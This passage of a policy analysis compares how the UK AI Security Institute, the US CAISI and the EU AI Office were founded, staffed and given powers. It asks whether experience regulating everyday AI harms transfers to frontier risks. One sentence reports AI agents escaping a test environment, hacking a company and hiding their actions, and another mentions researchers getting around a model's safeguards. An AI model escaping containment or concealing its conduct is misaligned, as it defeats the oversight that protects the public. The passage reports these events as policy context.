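Four days after the peers' report, the government published its response to the white paper consultation, which can serve as its answer on the main point. The government believed it was already doing both things. The existing regulators would keep their central role, and the most important ones had until the end of April to publish their plans for AI. The regulators would share £10 million to improve their skills and tools. The government also accepted that the developers of the most capable models might eventually need binding rules, but thought it too early to write them.

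This answer describes a reasonable division of labour, but its claim of balance is much less convincing. The taskforce had started with £100 million, ten times what all the regulators together now received for AI. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because regulators have other income and a team that runs experiments on large models needs expensive computers. But anyone who believed the strong version of the transfer claim would have expected the regulators to get more of the new money.

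The peers were right that AI would make ordinary crime easier, and the three years they considered have nearly passed without a catastrophe of the kind they described. But incidents in 2026 have made their request for warning signs look more urgent than their worry that extreme risks were getting too much attention. *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), describes how agents running on an OpenAI model escaped a test environment, hacked the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done. The government responded by announcing a team for incidents involving AI agents.

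### The renaming of February 2025

In February 2025 a new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement said that it would concentrate on the most serious risks with security implications, including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team, run jointly with the Home Office (the interior ministry), would study criminal misuse. The announcement also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Fifteen months earlier, the government had given bias as its first example of what the institute would explore.

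Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. Both statements can be true only if bias had never been a large part of that work, and the institute's early hiring and partnerships suggest that it hadn't been. The renaming therefore reflects how ministers wanted to describe the institute more than a change in its abilities. However, it ended the possibility of the institute spending years testing models for both bias and biological danger, which would have made it the best place in Britain to find out whether skill at one helps with the other.

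The new list of priorities also did not cleanly separate everyday harms from catastrophic ones. Fraud and child abuse images are everyday crimes that police forces and regulators were already working on. The institute kept them because they involve a malicious user, which made them a matter of security, while a biased answer usually involves no malice. Ministers therefore left an institute with a catastrophic-risk mandate working on some present harms, which they chose by whether somebody meant to do harm.

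The unit's history fits Stinchcombe's idea of imprinting. Since April 2023 it has had four names, and governments of two parties have described its purpose in at least three ways, but it is still a group of researchers who test models. In May 2024, nearly a year after Hogarth's arrival, the AI Security Institute reported more than 30 technical researchers, and by October 2026 ministers cited over a hundred technical experts. One of its two directors, Henry de Zoete, had advised Sunak on AI in 2023.

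### The institute in late 2026

The institute is well funded for a body of its kind. ABC News's comparison of the institute with its American counterpart implies a budget of about $80 million a year. When the government launched the institute in 2023, it promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with attracting leading technical people to government even though it pays less than private companies.

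It has become less clear which department the institute belongs to. By September 2026 the minister for AI belonged to both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but at the end of November the institute's website still placed it in the old science department. Nothing suggests that the reorganisation affected the institute's testing, which supports the earlier point that a body's parent organisation is weak evidence of what it can do.

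The institute still lacks legal powers. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and it repeated the commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws. Rough reports that, as of October 2026, the government had introduced no such bill. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 does let ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly for harms from illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power by October.

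That act deserves more attention in this debate because it is the closest thing in British law to a tool that lawmakers built mainly for a present AI harm and that could conceivably help with a larger one. Such help would fit the weak version of the transfer claim. But an unused power doesn't count as transfer, and a rule written to deal with illegal images may be little use for obtaining an unreleased model.

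The events of September 2026 showed how much the institute depends on other people's permission. The White House asked that American agencies review new OpenAI and Anthropic models first, and its stated reason was "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The Trump administration dropped the request after 17 days, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). During that time the institute had the same experts and tests, but they could not make up for its lost access to new models.

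A British law might not have prevented this. It could require companies to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain, but a developer facing conflicting demands from two governments might obey its own and delay the British release. In *Guardrails for growth*, published in November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. It still listed the lack of a statutory power to obtain models among the gaps that Parliament should close.

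The committee thought that neither a single new power nor the existing regulators would be enough, so it suggested combining five approaches: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. Several of these resemble ordinary harm regulation. British law, for example, has long imposed a general duty to prevent harm on employers whose workplaces might injure people. In effect, the committee proposed applying the legal methods of harm regulation to a field where the state's expertise had developed separately. It also insisted that the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide what risks are acceptable, with researchers informing its decisions.

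The institute's directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, set out their warning at the end of November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham read parts of it to senior MPs on 30 November, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof these methods would work on more powerful systems.

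The founding paper expressed the hope that evaluations would act as "an early warning system", and in November 2026 the institute was providing such warnings. Burnham called it "a global asset" and credited Sunak with founding it. He told MPs that his statement was based partly on the institute's work and partly on conversations with other leaders and with AI companies, where some people wanted governments to step in. The institute has real influence even though nobody has to obey it. A consumer authority would probably have found it harder to get the prime minister to repeat its warnings about superhuman machines in public.

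Burnham then proposed four principles for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. Under these, humans should be able to control AI at every level, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how well developers manage those risks, and AI should serve good ends. He suggested that the experts might work inside the AI companies. That would give testers much better access than they have now, if the companies agreed or a law required it.

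A week later the government made clear that a British law was unlikely to do so. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory independent testing when he spoke on the BBC. According to Business Quarter, he pointed to the concentration of frontier development in the United States and China. The MPs had taken the same fact as a reason to give the institute firmer rights in the one market that Parliament controls, while Reynolds took it as a reason not to risk losing the models altogether. Which of them is right depends on how much the developers value British customers. The 17 days in autumn are not evidence either way, because the American government interrupted the access, not the companies.

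## The United States: a new unit inside a measurement agency

The American government also placed its frontier testers outside the harm regulators, but it put them in a much older agency. The US AI Safety Institute began inside NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency, whose staff had studied bias in AI software for years but could not punish anyone for it. The American case is therefore harder to classify than the British one. If experience with everyday AI harms helps with severe ones, NIST is one of the first places where the benefit should appear.

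### An agency that measures

Congress founded NIST in 1901 because American measurement lagged behind Britain's and Germany's and was holding back American industry. Its scientists now work in areas such as atomic clocks, power grids and computer chips. NIST calls itself a "non-regulatory" agency, and companies can mostly choose whether to follow the methods and standards it publishes. Others can make a standard compulsory, as when a federal department writes it into a contract, but NIST itself can't fine a company or order it to change a product.

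Face recognition is the best example of the agency's earlier AI work. Since 2000, NIST has run tests in which developers voluntarily submit their software and staff try it on photographs the developers haven't seen. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) compared the error rates of 189 algorithms across race, age and sex. It focused on false positives, where the software matches photographs of two different people. When the software compared two photographs, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it, these errors were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and Black faces as for white ones.

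Police use the software differently, to search for one face in a large database. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that the team tested this task on 1.6 million FBI mugshots and found more false positives for African American women. A false positive here could lead to a false accusation. But some algorithms did not show this disparity, and the fairest were also among the most accurate.

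In both this procedure and a frontier evaluation, a company voluntarily gives software to a government laboratory, whose staff run it many times on secret material and count the results. The main difference is that every pair of photographs has a right answer, while evaluators have no known answer to check against when they test whether a chatbot could help an amateur release a virus.

NIST's broadest work on AI before the institute was the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides the work into four functions: making people responsible for risk (govern), working out where a system will operate and whom it might hurt (map), testing the system (measure) and acting on the results (manage). A bank with a loan-scoring program might map the applicants it could wrongly refuse, measure refusals by race, and manage the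 problem by retraining or dropping the program.

Most of the harms in the framework are of this everyday kind, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to a company's reputation. The framework calls for development to stop where catastrophic risks are present, but it gives no method for finding out whether they are. In July 2024 NIST added a companion guide for generative AI that lists 12 risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The guide extended a framework designed mainly for present harms to cover a catastrophic one, at least on paper. An organisation that followed it would know to check its model for weapons knowledge, but would still need somebody to write the test.

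### The regulators that already had powers

The American harm regulators had meanwhile announced that they didn't need new laws to deal with AI. On 25 April 2023, four federal bodies issued a joint statement on bias in automated systems: the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition; the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau; the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and the civil rights division of the Justice Department. They said existing law applied to automated systems as it did to any other practice. For example, a lender that used an algorithm still had to tell a rejected applicant why, and an employer couldn't excuse discrimination by blaming its hiring software.

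The FTC had issued statements and also taken action against companies. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face recognition algorithms it had developed with customers' pictures. The company had misled those customers about how it used face recognition. In December 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition to watch shoppers, after the system had wrongly flagged people as shoplifters. NIST had measured errors of this kind for years, but it took a regulator to stop a company from using a system that made them.

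Several reasons likely explain why the FTC did not become the home for frontier testing, even though it can make a company delete an algorithm. It was an independent commission, which President Biden could encourage but not simply order to take on a new task, whereas NIST belonged to a department under his direct control. The FTC also acts mostly against unfair or deceptive business practices, and an unreleased model has not yet been used to deceive anyone. In the Everalbum case, its power over the algorithms came from how the company had treated its customers and had little to do with what the algorithms could do.

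Companies' lack of trust in the FTC was probably a further problem. By July 2023 the FTC was investigating OpenAI over its handling of personal data and over false statements that ChatGPT made about people. A company is unlikely to volunteer its unreleased models to an agency that is investigating it. But the FTC can also demand documents that a company doesn't volunteer. By choosing NIST, the administration gave up that power in exchange for a host that companies would talk to.

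These reasons don't rule out that FTC staff could have learned to test frontier models. The commission's technology office was only two months old when the regulators issued their statement, and the government never gave it the job.

### The founding in November 2023

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered both kinds of harm. It dealt with discrimination, privacy, workers and consumers, and it also required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they trained models above a certain size and to share the results of their safety tests. For these reporting requirements Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The order also required NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming.

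Two days later Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in a speech at the American embassy in London, on the first day of the Bletchley summit. She acknowledged that AI might enable cyberattacks and biological weapons on a scale that could endanger humanity. She then argued that some present harms also feel existential to the people who suffer them. Of a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" Her other examples were a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition.

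This is a strong argument about who deserves protection and how much the harms matter. But Harris did not claim that preventing one kind of harm teaches a government to prevent the other. A team that can find the flaw in the pensioner's insurance software may not be able to recognize a dangerous answer to a virology question.

The White House presented the new institute as a direct continuation of NIST's earlier work. It announced that the institute would put the Risk Management Framework into practice by creating tools and benchmarks for finding dangerous capabilities. On this account, the institute would supply the tests that the framework lacked.

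### Where the institute's parts came from

Biden and Harris set up the new unit in response to the sudden arrival of generative AI and a British summit about its extreme risks, but they insisted on also talking about people harmed by AI in everyday ways. Its parent organisation, NIST, had studied everyday harms but not regulated them.

The first leaders had more varied backgrounds than their British counterparts. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* names Elizabeth Kelly as the first director, from February 2024, and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. Kelly came from the White House, where she had been an economic adviser and worked on the executive order's provisions on competition, privacy, workers and consumers. Tabassi was a NIST scientist who had worked on measuring fingerprint image quality and then led the Risk Management Framework.

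In April 2024 the Commerce Department named Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. He had worked at OpenAI and founded the research organisation that housed ARC Evals, the British taskforce's most important early partner. Other new leaders included a human rights specialist from the White House's AI office and a Stanford political philosopher. None of them came from the FTC or another harm regulator.

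Tabassi's career is the clearest link in either country between work on everyday AI problems and a frontier-risk body. She brought a measurement scientist's expertise to a senior technical job at the institute. But the government also hired Christiano, evidently because officials thought the institute needed someone from the small field of frontier safety research and did not expect NIST's existing staff to supply that knowledge.

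The early methods suggest the same. The institute's first joint tests with its British counterpart, in late 2024, covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, but not bias. The tests of an Anthropic model also covered its safeguards. NIST's statistical expertise is easier to trace. In a later guide to evaluating language models, NIST urges testers to state the statistical model they use to analyse their results. A tester who has asked a model 600 questions needs to decide whether the score describes only those questions or a larger set of similar ones, and the uncertainty is larger in the second case. This advice draws on measurement science and applies equally to tests of bias and tests of weapons knowledge.

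The institute received no legal powers. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier companies. The compulsory reports under Biden's order were the responsibility of the wider Commerce Department, and their legal basis was defence law.

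Judging by its first year, the American institute made modest use of people and methods from an agency that had experience of everyday AI harms but was not a regulator. This supports the moderate version of the transfer claim for general skills, such as designing a fair test and analysing the results, but gives much less support for the transfer of knowledge about the dangers themselves.

### A change of purpose

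President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the legal basis for the compulsory reports. The institute stayed open because the Commerce Department had set it up separately. In June Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he told the centre to concentrate on national security. In July the White House told NIST, in its AI action plan, to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the Risk Management Framework.

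British ministers had dropped bias from their institute's priorities four months before Lutnick's announcement. In both countries, weapons and cyberattacks remained priorities for the bodies testing frontier models. The American centre also acquired commercial and diplomatic aims that fit oddly with testing. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the centre's five focus areas as spreading AI through the American economy, shaping the international environment in favour of American AI, following the competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. NIST now also tasks the centre with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A body with this duty might find it awkward to publish a result that gives a foreign regulator grounds to act.

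The testing continued and in some ways grew. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, including some of the companies missing from the 2024 agreements. The centre had renegotiated those earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directions. As in Britain, new leaders described the purpose differently, but the work stayed recognisably the same.

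### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 CAISI lost its central role in the government's plans. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, set up a new system for examining frontier models and put other agencies in charge of it. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the lead to three of them: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to defend civilian networks. They must consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

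The agencies first develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the NSA uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids or banks. These partners get early access so that they can fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers find them. Trump also specified that this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

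Commerce came close to having an even smaller role. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, notes that a May draft left the commerce secretary out of the consultation and allowed 90 days of access instead of 30. According to *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the American research non-profit Center for AI Safety, reports suggested that some officials had wanted traditional security agencies to handle the security side of AI.

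The order looks for capacity in a new place, the NSA. It does not involve harm regulators, and it partly bypasses the specialist body. The NSA's experts have long experience of breaking into computers and protecting them, so their skills apply directly to models that do the same. Those skills apply much less to biological weapons or to a model that resists its operators, and the classified tests cover only cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service sees a broader shift from AI safety, which includes making systems behave as people want, to security against attackers.

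The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. Because the process is classified, outside experts have little chance to catch a mistake. The federation wants independent research centres that already work for the government to check the assessments. It also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, a task that would suit an agency that writes standards.

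### The halt to publication

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story. Some of these officials' colleagues thought the order had handed CAISI's existing work to a new group. CAISI was still to test models and share its findings within government.

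It can be reasonable to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model finds security flaws might help an attacker. But a public body without legal powers relies heavily on publicising its findings, because embarrassment may be the only penalty a company faces. In a letter of 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the centre publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models.

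The halt was partial. On 17 July NIST (2026) released the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It has also continued to publish guidance, including practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of models. These exceptions suggest that the centre is free to criticise Chinese models and give general advice but says little in public about the American models it tests before release. The administration has not announced such a rule, but if it exists, the public learns least about the most capable models.

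### Leaders, money and the line to the White House

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The British taskforce had hired from the same small field, but Britain tolerated ties like Burns's.

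The centre's annual budget is $10 million, ABC News reported in November. That is the same as in March 2024, though the models and the number of companies under agreement have changed a great deal since. Cummings (2026), in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, gives a figure of $55 million for the 2026 financial year, but that probably includes AI work elsewhere in NIST. OpenAI has asked the government to give the centre more money and support, an unusual request from a company whose products the centre tests.

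NIST's website confirms the centre's latest name, CAISSI, but the reported informal line to the White House is less certain. Two former officials described it anonymously to the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried on 8 November. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a similar account from the news website The Information, in which three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months before.

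The two accounts support each other, but both depend on anonymous officials, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. If the accounts are right, we can infer little about who directs the centre's work from its place on NIST's organisation chart. Some critics fear that political appointees could soften its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it influence and money, much as direct access to Rishi Sunak helped the British taskforce.

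### Stopping a model with trade law

The American government used a power unrelated to the testing centre when it forced a frontier model off the market. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave a version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. Three days later Lutnick sent the company a letter that required a government licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model.

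Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and the government had learned of it. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos again. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called this a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

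The power came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict the export of technology that matters to national security. Lutnick also relied on a regulation meant to keep goods away from foreign military intelligence services. The department has often sent such private letters to companies that export chip-making equipment to China. But according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), no earlier letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

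Lawyers also doubted that the act reached that far. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the letter.

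The testing centre's role in the decision is unclear. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that this was CAISI's job, S&P Global (2026) reported. But he apparently did not say that the centre had tested Fable before Lutnick sent the letter, or that it had recommended sending it.

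Anthropic's account suggests that CAISI may have been less worried than the people with the legal power. The company says that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same software flaws that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify. It trained an additional filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and it says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an interest in presenting the matter this way, and CAISI published no report that could be used to check the account. The Center for AI Safety fairly points out that Anthropic itself had thought Mythos too dangerous to release to everyone, so a reliable way past Fable's safeguards would be a serious problem.

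The source of the power matters most for the transfer claim. Congress wrote export law to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, and no agency acquired this power by dealing with biased software or faked photographs. Biden's compulsory reports had also rested on a defence law. So the federal government used national security law both times it compelled frontier developers to do something. Stix and Maas's argument that governments can use second-best tools in a hurry looks sound here, but the tools did not come from regulating present AI harms.

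The episode also makes the new system look less voluntary. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in Trump's order. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, although the order says it does not create one. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to set out a fair and transparent process for doing so. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to single companies.

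Trade law is also a poor fit for the danger. It worked quickly on Fable because the model ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, but it could not have recalled an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. It also restricted access by nationality, which has little to do with whether someone intends to attack a hospital's computers. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable.

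## The European Union: a regulator for many harms that was given frontier duties

The European Union was already writing a general law on AI when frontier models arrived, so it did not need to extend trade law to cover them. The EU AI Office now enforces that law against the companies that build frontier models, and its staff also help apply it to everyday harms. Of the three main bodies, it is the closest to a harm regulator that took on catastrophic risks. That makes it a good place to look for capacity transfer, although it had hardly regulated anything when its frontier duties began.

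### A product-safety law with a late addition

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its officials treated AI much as EU law treats toys and lifts, which manufacturers must show are safe before selling them. They sorted AI systems by use. They wanted to ban a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and to set strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan.

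The 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their use. General-purpose models have no single use, and the proposal contained no specific duties for the companies that make them. National governments started drafting such duties before ChatGPT appeared, and the European Parliament went further afterwards. In December 2023, negotiators agreed on separate rules for general-purpose models. Every provider must document its models, and providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

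Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the Commission's examples, which include biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks, but also manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

Tokson and colleagues argued that a law on present harms gives legislators something to amend when a new threat appears. Roughly this happened in the EU, which was already negotiating a bill on everyday harms and added frontier duties to it. Britain had chosen not to legislate and still has no such duties. But nobody had yet enforced the AI Act when the EU added these duties, so the EU's advantage came from having a draft rather than from experience of applying the law.

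### The founding decision

The European Commission set up the office before the Act became law. Its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February, "as a matter of urgency", so that preparations could start. The office's main purpose is to implement and enforce the Act. It also has to monitor AI markets, help with the EU's international work on AI, and speed up the use of trustworthy AI for economic growth, so it both regulates the industry and promotes it.

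The decision describes harm in the usual terms of EU regulation. AI can harm "public interests and fundamental rights", and the main examples of public interests are health and safety. The decision does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, all of which the British institute's founding paper had discussed less than three months earlier. Severe risks are covered by two of the office's technical tasks. It must develop ways to evaluate what general-purpose models can do, especially very large ones with systemic risks, and watch for unforeseen risks from such models.

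The decision also made the office part of the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT), the Commission's department for digital policy, rather than a separate agency. The Commission makes the formal decisions in the office's cases, including those to impose fines.

### Which units were new

The Commission formed the office by restructuring DG CNECT's former Department A, according to Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024). Lucilla Sioli, previously the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, became its head. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) names the people who would run four of the office's five units.

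The regulation unit had the clearest predecessor, since its head, Kilian Gross, had been in charge of developing and coordinating AI policy at DG CNECT. The robotics unit continued the Commission's long-standing work of funding research. The innovation unit's tasks, according to European Interest's *EU seeks to ensure safe and trustworthy AI*, included running a network of business advice centres that was older than the office. A fourth unit, for "societal good", promoted uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis. This was also familiar work for the Commission, but the unit is harder to match to one earlier team.

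The AI Safety unit had no obvious predecessor. Its job was to identify the systemic risks of very capable models, possible ways to reduce them, and methods of testing. When the office opened on 29 May 2024, the posts of unit head and chief scientific adviser were both vacant. The Commission had filled the posts that called for knowledge of regulation, research funding or industrial policy, but not the two that most needed knowledge of frontier models. Hogarth had found much the same shortage in London a year earlier. Slow hiring, which is common in Brussels, could partly explain the vacancies.

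Under the founding decision, permanent officials would come from within DG CNECT, and an EU technology programme would pay for staff on other contracts. The office has since reached roughly the size the Commission planned. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that it had more than 140 staff. More than 40 of them worked in the AI Safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity", according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

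Her answer covered the staff's skills but not their previous employers, so it is unclear how many had worked for a harm regulator. A cybersecurity specialist, for example, might have come from a bank, a university or a national agency. The office's Lead Scientific Adviser is Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, whose appointment appears in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

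### The five tests applied

The AI Office was created for mixed reasons. The Commission needed people to enforce a law it had designed for everyday harms. But national authorities were always going to handle most high-risk systems, while the AI Office has sole authority over general-purpose models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains. Without those models, the Commission might have managed with a much smaller team.

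Its parent organisation, DG CNECT, is a harm regulator. The European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* lists the rules that the department enforces, which cover online platforms, digital markets and AI. DG CNECT also funds research and promotes European industry.

The first staff whose earlier jobs are known were policy officials. They knew how to write rules for AI and get 27 governments to agree to them, but investigating a company that breaks those rules takes different skills.

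The regulator's methods came largely from outside. Independent experts drafted the code of practice that tells companies how to meet their duties, in a process with nearly 1,000 participants, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). One of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, who had also advised the British taskforce. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to the code, but Meta declined.

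The office's strongest link to harm regulation is its legal powers, which come from a product-safety law, the AI Act. The office is much like the invented Model Testing Unit, since its parent organisation and powers come from harm regulation and most of its testing expertise comes from elsewhere. The main difference is that the unit's consumer authority had years of practice with its product safety act, while the AI Act was new to everyone.

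### What platform regulation supplied

The AI Office's most likely source of practical experience was a neighbouring team in DG CNECT that enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content, and the Commission can fine them if they don't. The team had been enforcing the law for about three years when the AI Office received its own powers.

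They probably supplied a procedure. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/814* (2023) set rules for handling cases under the Digital Markets Act, which limits the market power of large technology companies. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1201* (2023) did the same for the DSA two months later. The Commission's AI rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), have almost the same title as both.

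The similarities extend to small details. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2023), which accompanied a draft of the DSA rules, covered the format and length of a company's written reply. The AI rules have a similar annex, which in draft allowed 50 pages in at least 12-point type. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Enforcement of AI models’ rules in preparation by EU Commission*, reported that the Commission was "drawing on precedents" for the AI rules. Those precedents were probably the two earlier regulations.

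This borrowing is useful because a court can annul a fine if the procedure was unfair. But it is weak evidence for the transfer claim. The Digital Markets Act deals with competition, and EU competition officials were sending companies preliminary findings and reading their replies long before AI was a regulatory concern. The procedure comes mostly from the Commission's general experience of investigating large companies.

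The chapter on access to models has much less precedent. The Commission can demand a model's weights (its internal parameters), source code and hosting infrastructure. It can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and require the company to turn off any logging that would track what the evaluators do. PPC Land judged that the draft went considerably further than conventional inspections.

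The obvious source of testing methods was the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which the Commission set up in 2023 to give technical help with the DSA. Its researchers study the algorithms that decide what people see on large platforms. Those algorithms are a form of AI and their harms are already occurring, so the centre is the EU's best candidate for capacity transfer in the strict sense. Under its founding decision, the AI Office must work with the centre on testing general-purpose models. The centre also has a place on the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*.

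Some of the centre's skills ought to carry over to frontier models. A researcher who uses hundreds of dummy accounts to find out what a video app shows teenagers is studying a system from the outside, much as evaluators study a chatbot. But the duty to cooperate is only an intention, not evidence that anyone has used the centre's methods on a frontier model.

There is less sign that people moved from the platform team. Staff could have come from anywhere in DG CNECT, but none of the unit heads whose earlier posts are known came from that team. The Commission was also short of platform enforcers, and in 2025 it planned to expand the platform enforcement directorate and split it in two (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission remaps digital department to bolster platform, cyber, AI teams*).

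The two teams have since worked on different parts of the same problem. In January 2026, when sexually explicit manipulated images from the chatbot Grok spread on the social network X, the Commission opened its investigation under the DSA, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission has also designated ChatGPT under the DSA because of its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. OpenAI therefore has to assess "systemic risks" under two laws, and the phrase has a different meaning in each. Karathanasis points out in *AI Act and DSA* that the AI Act starts from a model's capabilities, while the DSA starts from a platform's effects.

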